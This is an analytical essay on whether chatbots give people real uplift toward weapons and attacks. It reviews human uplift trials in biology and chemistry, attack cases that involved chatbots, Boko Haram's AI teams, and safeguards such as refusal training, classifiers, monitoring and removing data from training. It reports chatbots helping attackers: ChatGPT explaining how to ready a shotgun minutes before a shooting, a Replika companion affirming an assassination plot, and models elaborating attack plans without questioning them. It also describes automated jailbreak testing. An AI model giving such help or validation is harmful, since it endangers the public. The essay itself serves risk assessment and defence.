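Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners straighten a buckled bicycle wheel. She recruits 100 people who have never done it and randomly assigns 50 to work with ordinary internet access and 50 to work with the internet and a chatbot. She doesn't let them choose their group because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more skilled or more patient, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. A judge who doesn't know which group each wheel came from then measures how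 straight it is. If 10 people succeed in the internet group and 20 in the chatbot group, the success rate rises from 20% to 40%, a measured uplift of 20 percentage points.

Chance can produce a gap between the groups in a trial, or hide a real one. A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Power is low when the groups are small or when the task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group succeeds. If a trial with low power finds no significant difference, a large one may still exist.

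Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they give them substitute tasks. In some studies, volunteers write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. The plan can cover the whole attack, but the experts can only guess whether it would work. In other studies, volunteers do harmless hands-on work that takes similar skills. This tests their practical skills, but only for the steps that the harmless task shares with the dangerous one.

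Keeping AI away from the control group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI-written answers, that people in the control group can use a chatbot at home, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Each would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

No comparable experiment seems to have informed the 1990s debate. The Justice Department surveyed texts and reviewed case files for its study, but it did not compare people who had a manual with people who had none. Researchers at the time could also have used a harmless substitute task, giving one group access to a library and the other online access.

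### Writing a plan

The first trials tested models that are now far out of date. RAND, an American research organization, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus chatbots from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 100 biology experts and students. Those with its GPT-4 model scored slightly higher on written tasks than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

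In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25 percent for the internet group, 42 percent for people using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for people using Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

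The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group. This was within the range Anthropic had decided beforehand was acceptable, which went up to 2.8, and well below the ratio of five that it thought would add significant risk. But the groups were tiny, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages could lie anywhere within those margins, the true ratio could be anything from about 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, named after its third safety level, the company acknowledged that it had not yet determined whether the model required them, so the decision to add them doesn't mean that the model had crossed Anthropic's danger threshold. The trial is still fairly good evidence that Opus 4 improved written plans.

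Such trials were rare at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running one, though it apparently left out OpenAI's older study.

Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies unconventional threats, later ran a much larger planning trial, with 527 participants. Most had taken at least one relevant college science course, but none had completed a degree in the subject. Each played a fictional attacker with a limited budget, $7,500 in three of the four scenarios. One group planned with a search engine and another with an unreleased AI model, which Gupta and colleagues do not name. A third group wrote plans with a search engine and revised them the next day with the model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

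Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, in both new and revised plans. This standard was strict, since a model that greatly helped people start a plan but not revise one would have failed it. The model met the standard only for radiological plans. It helped least with biology, the subject of most other trials. Amazon then gave the model more safety training, updated its content filters, and reported that a retest no longer found material uplift.

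The Amazon trial shows why a good answer is weak evidence of uplift. Graders rated the model's instruction as at least equal to that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in 69 percent of the chemical plans. Yet the chemical plans overall were not materially better than those people wrote with a search engine. A compliance test would have counted most of the model's answers on these plans as safeguard failures.

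Anthropic has also run a planning trial in which PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. The trial tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two fatal errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when it wrote protocols by itself, so the biologists had apparently added little.

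In a second trial, ten such biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. A beginner would be even less likely to notice that such an idea wouldn't work.

Anthropic's judgment of later models is more worrying. It wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons. Both are overall judgments based on many kinds of evidence, so they do not measure the size of an effect as a trial does. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly said that the company was treating its new models as having high biological and chemical capability.

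The small trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is much weaker evidence. Reflection, which makes open-weight models, gave 20 people without science or engineering backgrounds five hours to plan how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Ten used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

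Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial could not show this, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. At most it could show whether Beam helped more than Kimi, and 20 people are too few even for that. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users 6.6, but one of the ten Kimi users scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which makes sense when comparing averages. But for a weapon that could kill enormous numbers of people, the most successful user may matter more than the rest of the group.

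### Doing the work

A plan that earns a high grade may still be useless to someone who can't carry it out. The largest test of this took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, when the research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network.

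Participants had to learn five skills that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, they worked with a harmless virus of a type that doctors use in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only nine successes, the trial could not reveal much about completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the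 odds of success.

Other measures give weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the internet group did. In an unplanned analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

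In its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site says the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means making beginners several times as likely to succeed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models gave no help.

Some researchers doubt that a trial like this should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes trying out a protocol on volunteers and concludes that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, instead of seeking statistical power. Doing so would teach them more about why people fail. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of how much the model helps, and it can't get that from descriptions of a few volunteers.

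### Troubleshooting and tacit knowledge

Some biologists have written tests of the practical problems that laboratory workers face, such as working out why an experiment failed. These tests come closer to tacit knowledge than a textbook exam does, because many of the answers come from experience. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (*In silico* means on a computer.)

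Newer models do even better. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous viruses, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model beat every earlier one on three of the four knowledge tests the biosecurity group used. But these tests measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. A beginner may not know which details to mention, or may describe the problem wrongly.

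Zhang and colleagues tested whether 57 novices could use this knowledge. The novices solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study compared those who could use several mid-2025 models with those who had only the internet. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% |
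| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Computer exercise in DNA design | 17% | 78% | not given |
| Long virology exercise, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | not given |

These are large gains. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, though this let the researchers compare the same people under both conditions.

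For the task in the last row of the table, the researchers gave everybody the published paper that explained the method, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. This suggests that much of AI's value on the other tasks may come from finding the right source and picking out what matters in it. If so, someone who already has a good manual might gain much less from AI. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

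The laboratory trial is better evidence on tacit knowledge, because its participants had to use their hands. One task was to keep human cells growing for several generations, which requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Chatbots seemed to help most with this task, where they should have helped least if they were useless for practical skill. Sixty-nine percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session.

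The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, even though much of that task was working out on a computer which pieces and materials to use. The models often gave wrong answers, and people who relied on them requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. So the models of mid-2025 failed partly because they lacked accurate *explicit* knowledge, which later models are likely to have.

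More than half of the internet group also learned to grow the cells, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a teacher. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed, because people normally learn this skill from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a beginner how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to put into words. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge may therefore be knowledge that nobody had shown clearly enough.

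Unlike a video, a chatbot can respond to a particular mistake. But the user first has to notice the mistake and describe or photograph it, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used AI that could take in video and speech, which should make troubleshooting easier, but found the interfaces still unpolished.

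Interactive help can supply some of what a printed manual leaves out, mostly by helping a learner find explanations faster. A learner still needs practice to develop steady hands and judgment. Experts surveyed for Anthropic's 2025 report generally agreed that tacit knowledge was important, but some thought that people exaggerate how much of a barrier it is.

### Beginners and trained people

In principle, AI could help trained people more than beginners, because trained people ask better questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit most, and that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply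 fail to spot errors outside their own field.

The trials have not settled how the benefit of AI help depends on a person's training. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trials included only people with PhD-level training, while Amazon excluded both complete beginners and anyone with a relevant degree. Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI in the cell-growing task, and found no clear difference. But nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the researchers could not have learned much about trained people. A convincing answer would require giving the same task to beginners, students and professional biologists, each with and without AI.

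### Objections to the trials

Some critics would say the tasks are too short. Two days is little time compared with the months Breivik spent on his farm, and even the eight-week laboratory trial gave participants only about 156 hours. A longer trial might show more uplift if learners had time to work through their mistakes with the chatbot, or less if the internet group caught up.

The laboratory trial also made the work much easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to hide from the police or run a whole project from start to finish. Both groups had these advantages, so they don't make the comparison unfair, but the success rates are weak evidence of how many people could produce a virus at home.

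None of the participants wanted to hurt anyone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that rewards can greatly affect how well people do. Most of the staff who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. A committed attacker might persist for much longer and put more effort into getting useful answers from the AI. But he would have to work in secret, and fear could make him careless or make him give up.

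The age of the models is a more serious problem. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its report appeared six months later, so by December 2026 the models it tested were well over a year old. A finding that AI helped little goes out of date quickly, since a better model may help where the old one failed. Evidence that it helped substantially probably lasts longer, because newer models are unlikely to know less, although their makers may have added safeguards.

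Most of the trials used models without some or all of their normal safeguards, so they measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer would get. That is the right test for an open-weight model, which users can alter. For a chatbot that a company runs, it shows what would happen if the safeguards failed. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6 percent of the people with AI "reported little difficulty" getting dangerous information despite the safeguards. But their detailed results show only that these people gave no indication of difficulty, a group that includes anyone who never mentioned the subject.

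AI companies ran many of these studies on their own products, and chose the tasks, the thresholds and often the outside graders. A company has an obvious reason to find its model safe to release, and Reflection drew a more reassuring conclusion than its data allowed. Anthropic's 2025 trial is a partial counterexample, since it led the company to accept costly safeguards even though the measured ratio was below the company's own limit. The laboratory trial was more independent, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, calls for larger human trials and independent risk assessments.

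### No trial with explosives

Most of these trials concern biology, because a biological weapon could kill far more people than a homemade bomb. Amazon's trial also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these trials tested whether AI helps people make conventional explosives, the subject of the 1990s debate, so their results may not apply to explosives.

AI may help less with bomb-making, because the instructions are already easy to find. In the one exercise where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key document, AI provided no measurable benefit. But many would-be bombers had instructions and still failed, and an AI that answers question after question could help them more than another text would.

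In the laboratory trial, people with AI got further through the work but did not finish it more often. A beginner who fails halfway through producing a harmless virus loses some time and materials, but one who gets halfway to making a bomb may already have something that can kill him or the people next door. Researchers could substitute a harmless craft that also takes practice for explosives, but participants in such a trial would not fear mistakes or be injured by them.

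## Plots and attacks in which chatbots were used

Nobody has run a trial to find out whether AI helps people make explosives, but some people who planned real attacks have used chatbots. In October 2026, three researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist Use of Conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots were used. It covers only the use of AI to prepare attacks, not its widespread use to make propaganda.

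ICCT also reports identifying "at least eleven" plots involving AI since the start of 2025. This is compatible with the count of twelve, because eleven is a minimum and covers only plots since that date. The twelfth could be an older case or one that came to light late. Both numbers are small compared with the 74 attacks and foiled plots that ISD counted in the United States in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough, since ISD used a broader definition and the police don't always disclose whether a suspect used a chatbot.

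ICCT says AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities." That may be true of propaganda, but a dozen plots on two continents in almost two years are weak evidence that it is true of attacks. ICCT describes all twelve plots as "supported" by chatbots, which could mean a great deal of help or very little. Its account opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning" but kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped him, if at all.

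In the cases with more public detail, people asked chatbots about weapons and explosives, when a building would be crowded, how to avoid the police, and what happens to attackers afterwards. Some also described violent fantasies or suicidal thoughts.

Such cases have become more common, and *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes the increase as a surge. Some increase was inevitable because ChatGPT alone now has more than 800 million users. If half of all would-be attackers use a chatbot for everyday purposes, about half of those arrested will have one on their phones, even if no chatbot ever helped plan an attack. Gill and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the internet.

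### Boko Haram's AI teams

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, found much more organized use in Nigeria. Her July 2026 study concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement whose insurgency has killed about 43,000 people. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

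The former members told her that in about 2023 Islamic State started training one Boko Haram faction to use AI. Islamic State also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Factions set up teams of five to 20 people who questioned chatbots and passed on the answers for daily operations. They asked about bombs, weapon repairs, tactics, logistics and what had gone wrong on earlier missions. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the products they used.

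One former fighter told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he was right, AI would weaken Kenney's argument about practice, but one of the study's own stories suggests that practice still matters. Fighters used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, copying a technique from a film. ASIS International cites this as successful problem-solving, and The Decoder adds that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Even with the chatbot's explanation, the riders had to learn to land by practicing. Few groups could carry on after losing that many people in training, and someone working alone would have only one attempt.

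Juelich's study is the best evidence so far that an armed group has made chatbots part of its routine, but it is weaker evidence of how much they helped. People who have left a violent movement may misremember what they did there, exaggerate how advanced it was, or play down their own part. Interviewing most people more than once would have given Juelich a chance to check their stories, but 27 people are too few to show how common AI use was across the movement. Measuring how much the chatbots helped would require comparing attacks by units that had AI teams with attacks by similar units that did not. Even then, it would be hard to separate the chatbots' effect from that of Islamic State's human trainers.

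The AI use described in the study dates mainly from 2024. AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, and models have also become far more capable. The study could therefore overstate or understate what Boko Haram can get from a chatbot today. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional."

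These findings may not apply to someone working alone. Boko Haram had experienced fighters, money, weapons and people who could test an answer and report back. It has more in common with Northern Ireland's dissident republicans than with a solitary beginner.

### Five attacks

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people. In April 2026 Mother Jones reported that he had asked ChatGPT about using explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against illegal activities. The argument that the information was already available is probably right in this case. Livelsberger had years of military training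 and could have used a search engine. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but there is no sign that he depended on it.

On May 17, 2025, the second bomber, Guy Bartkus, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He believed that it was wrong to bring people into the world. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) includes the bombing in a list of attacks and plots that involved AI. A federal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, stated that Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus large amounts of a precursor and of experimenting with him while staying at his home. Park died in jail before he could stand trial. If the allegations are true, the chatbot's contribution is hard to separate from Park's, and Bartkus might well have managed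 without the chatbot.

On November 10, 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing more than a dozen people. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that, according to Tech Against Terrorism, a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. This doesn't establish the assistance described in the headline, since people can research a subject with a chatbot without getting useful help. Shortly before the blast, Indian police had seized a huge store of explosive material from a network that included several doctors, and they linked the attack to that network. A chatbot could not have obtained or stored this material for the network. ChatGPT may still have helped with the bomb itself, but judging that would require seeing the questions and answers.

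Two people died and six were injured in the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. The television station WCTV obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happened to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to make a shotgun ready to fire. ChatGPT explained how and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different shotgun model.

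This is the most direct practical help in any of the five cases. Ikner could have found the same answer in the gun's manual or a video, but ChatGPT gave it to him at once, when he had very little time left to look. The answer may not have affected how many people died, because he also had a handgun, and in the first days after the attack police did not know whether he had used the shotgun. The local sheriff said Ikner had taken part in some of his office's training programs.

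On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk, and banned the account. It discovered only after the attack that she had a second account.

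Neither OpenAI nor the police had published the flagged conversations by April 2026, so it was unclear whether ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar practical help, encouraged her, or only received her descriptions. She had access to guns and a long history of disturbing behavior, so she could probably have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Mother Jones also doubts that a report from OpenAI would necessarily have prevented the shooting. Police had already been to her home after she started a fire. They had also once confiscated guns there and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack.

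### What a chat log shows

When the Justice Department reviewed bombers' files in 1997, it often knew only that a suspect had owned a text. A chat log can show what a suspect asked, what answer he got and when. In a Florida case, WCTV could determine that the last answer came less than three minutes before the first victim was shot. In Finland, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025. He had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months, according to court documents cited by CNN. He asked about stabbing tactics, concealing evidence and mass killings. Detectives would have learned much less about his persistence from finding a printed manual.

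A chat log does not show whether the user followed the chatbot's advice, whether he already knew it, or what he would have done without it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to fix a jammed lock, gets a correct answer and burgles a house. Without the chatbot, he might have found a video within two minutes, or he might have given up and gone home. The log would be the same in both cases. Only something like an uplift trial could measure the difference the chatbot made.

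Chat logs can also make the chatbot look more important than a suspect's other sources, because detectives can count every question he typed but usually have no record of what a friend told him in person.

It can also be hard to tell a plan from a fantasy. In April 2025 authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathizer on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that investigators found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT logs full of his fantasies about violence and questions about producing and storing explosives. He may have been an attacker caught early, or he may never have gone further. British juries faced a similar problem with young men who owned *The Anarchist Cookbook*, although a chat log, unlike the book, contains the suspect's own words.

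Deciding whom to report is harder for a company because so few worrying users will ever attack anyone. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces "lots of false alarms." Suppose, for example, that a company flags 10,000 users a year for describing violence, and ten of them will later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, police will investigate 9,990 people who would never have attacked anyone. If it reports only the 100 who seem most dangerous, and five of them are future attackers, 95 percent of its reports will still be false alarms and it will have missed half of the attackers.

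### Encouragement and stated intentions

Manuals could encourage violence too, and the publishers of some jihadist magazines mainly wanted to inspire attacks. But a chatbot can tailor its encouragement to a user by flattering him, agreeing with his grievance or building on his plan.

The best-known example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent several weeks talking to an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika. Chail thought of himself as an assassin from *Star Wars*, and Sarai's replies went along with this. In December 2025, Allen called this the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalize himself toward political violence. The plan probably didn't originate with the chatbot, though. Chail had earlier applied for jobs he hoped would bring him close to the royal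 family, and he had serious mental health problems.

Professionals who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones that they were seeing more cases involving chatbots. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for what happens when vulnerable people look for someone to validate how they feel and can now get practical information in the same conversation. Another specialist, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases, said that technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power. If so, an answer that taught the user nothing new could still be dangerous because it could make him more committed, an effect that neither compliance tests nor uplift trials measure.

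This evidence comes mostly from confidential files, and most of the specialists spoke anonymously. They see only people who have already alarmed someone, so they can't say how often chatbots calm angry users. One said that individual examples don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, since attackers usually have several motives.

The British government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Jonathan Hall, is concerned about chatbots designed to recruit people. He tested a character on the website Character.ai whose creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. Allen thinks the creator was probably joking, and found little evidence that terrorists had built such chatbots for recruitment. Until terrorists can make chatbots that seek people out, a potential recruit would have to find one and keep talking to it.

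A chatbot can also respond to a stated intention in ways that reduce the danger, as Claude usually did in the CCDH and CNN test. Much depends on how clearly the user states his purpose. Mother Jones's reporter asked ChatGPT about keeping a rifle working and said he planned to practice rapid shooting, and ChatGPT gave him tips and encouragement. This is a weak example of a chatbot ignoring a threat, because a sport shooter might honestly have said the same.

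ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends testing chatbots in longer, escalating conversations and finding ways to intervene beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. The Tumbler Ridge case supports the second recommendation, since OpenAI closed one of the attacker's accounts but the attacker had another.

### Doubts about the size of the danger

Some researchers think the danger has been overstated. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) reviewed three early cases and concluded that AI had provided nothing that would have been difficult to get without it. It also thought at least two of the cases might not count as terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary," with terrorists relying mostly on ordinary commercial and open tools.

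Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion about Islamic State. They think AI makes the worst possible scenarios more severe but likely ones, such as help with planning, only moderately worse. They base this partly on what the group and its supporters have written. In June 2025 the magazine of its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published a statement that using AI was a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted it. The magazine's practical advice was mostly bland, and one suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. In the group's online forums, supporters discussed using AI for explosives, drones and cyberattacks, but they suggested ideas more often than they demonstrated results.

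GNET's conclusion fits most of the five attacks described above. However, GNET considered only whether attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, which is a weaker test than whether they would have. It also judged only a few early cases, before Juelich published her interviews. Juelich told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought," according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. She and CSIS could both be right, because a group can adopt a tool quickly and still gain only a little from it.

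Broekaert and Clarke warn against taking too much comfort from the small number of known cases. Authorities never publicly discuss many of the plots they foil, and small gains in efficiency can add up. But the same secrecy makes it just as hard to show that many more serious cases exist.

AI could also help attackers without making them better at building weapons. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that it might make plotters harder to detect, by advising them on how to avoid getting caught or by reducing their need to contact other people. Contact with others has exposed many plots, including Andrew Ibrahim's. Islamic State's "virtual planners" also used to advise attackers remotely, and intelligence agencies could intercept their messages. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over some of the planners' role.

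Plotters who ask ChatGPT instead of a person still leave a record with OpenAI, as Van Rootselaar did. They can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Broekaert and Clarke found an Islamic State supporter recommending such models because their users don't have to worry about a company that "may report you to the feds."

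## Rules and controls for AI answers compared with those for manuals

The Islamic State supporter who recommended open-weight models wanted to avoid being watched. Readers in the 1990s had less reason to worry about that, because nobody monitored how they used a text once they had a copy. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every exchange, so it has several opportunities to intervene.

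### Refusing, watching, banning and reporting

The most common measure is to train a model to refuse. After the model has learned from a huge amount of text, its maker gives it sample requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones. The trained model usually refuses such requests, but persistent people sometimes get an answer anyway. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's replies and block those that look dangerous.

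Anthropic tested such classifiers in early 2025 with 10,000 automated attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running them took about 24 percent more computing power. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, though this difference was small enough to be chance. If the increase was real, a service with 100 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse 380,000 more of them. Those refusals would mostly affect people who work with dangerous subjects, such as virologists. A company can loosen restrictions for vetted researchers, but this favors people at well-known institutions over students and independent scientists.

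Companies also watch for dangerous users. In *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, Bond (2026) describes how OpenAI's system flags conversations about potential harm for human reviewers, after which the company sometimes alerts the police. After the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI found an account connected to the suspect and gave the information to investigators. That may help a prosecution, but it came too late to prevent the shooting. It is hard to tell how many attacks such monitoring prevents, because a user whom the police visit may never have intended to attack anyone.

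The harm to privacy is easier to see. In 1995 Jerry Berman worried about FBI agents collecting what people had posted in public discussion groups. People tell chatbots things they would never post in public, including violent or suicidal thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect a stranger to read the conversation and perhaps call the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. They might then miss its advice to get help, or move to a model that nobody monitors.

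Banning a user is easy and intrudes less than calling the police, but the company can no longer see what that person does next. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society told Bond that the debate over when to notify the authorities starts too late, because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and validating. She has a point about users whom a chatbot encourages, but a less agreeable chatbot could still explain how to load a gun.

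### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published a rare measurement of how well this works when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to Kimi K3.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security-related material in the general data used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept general programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that material, giving each three attempts to exploit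 recently disclosed flaws in real software.

The version without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 solved only 33.3 percent. The new training would have added 57.2 percentage points without the removal, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker who can choose among many targets may need only one success.

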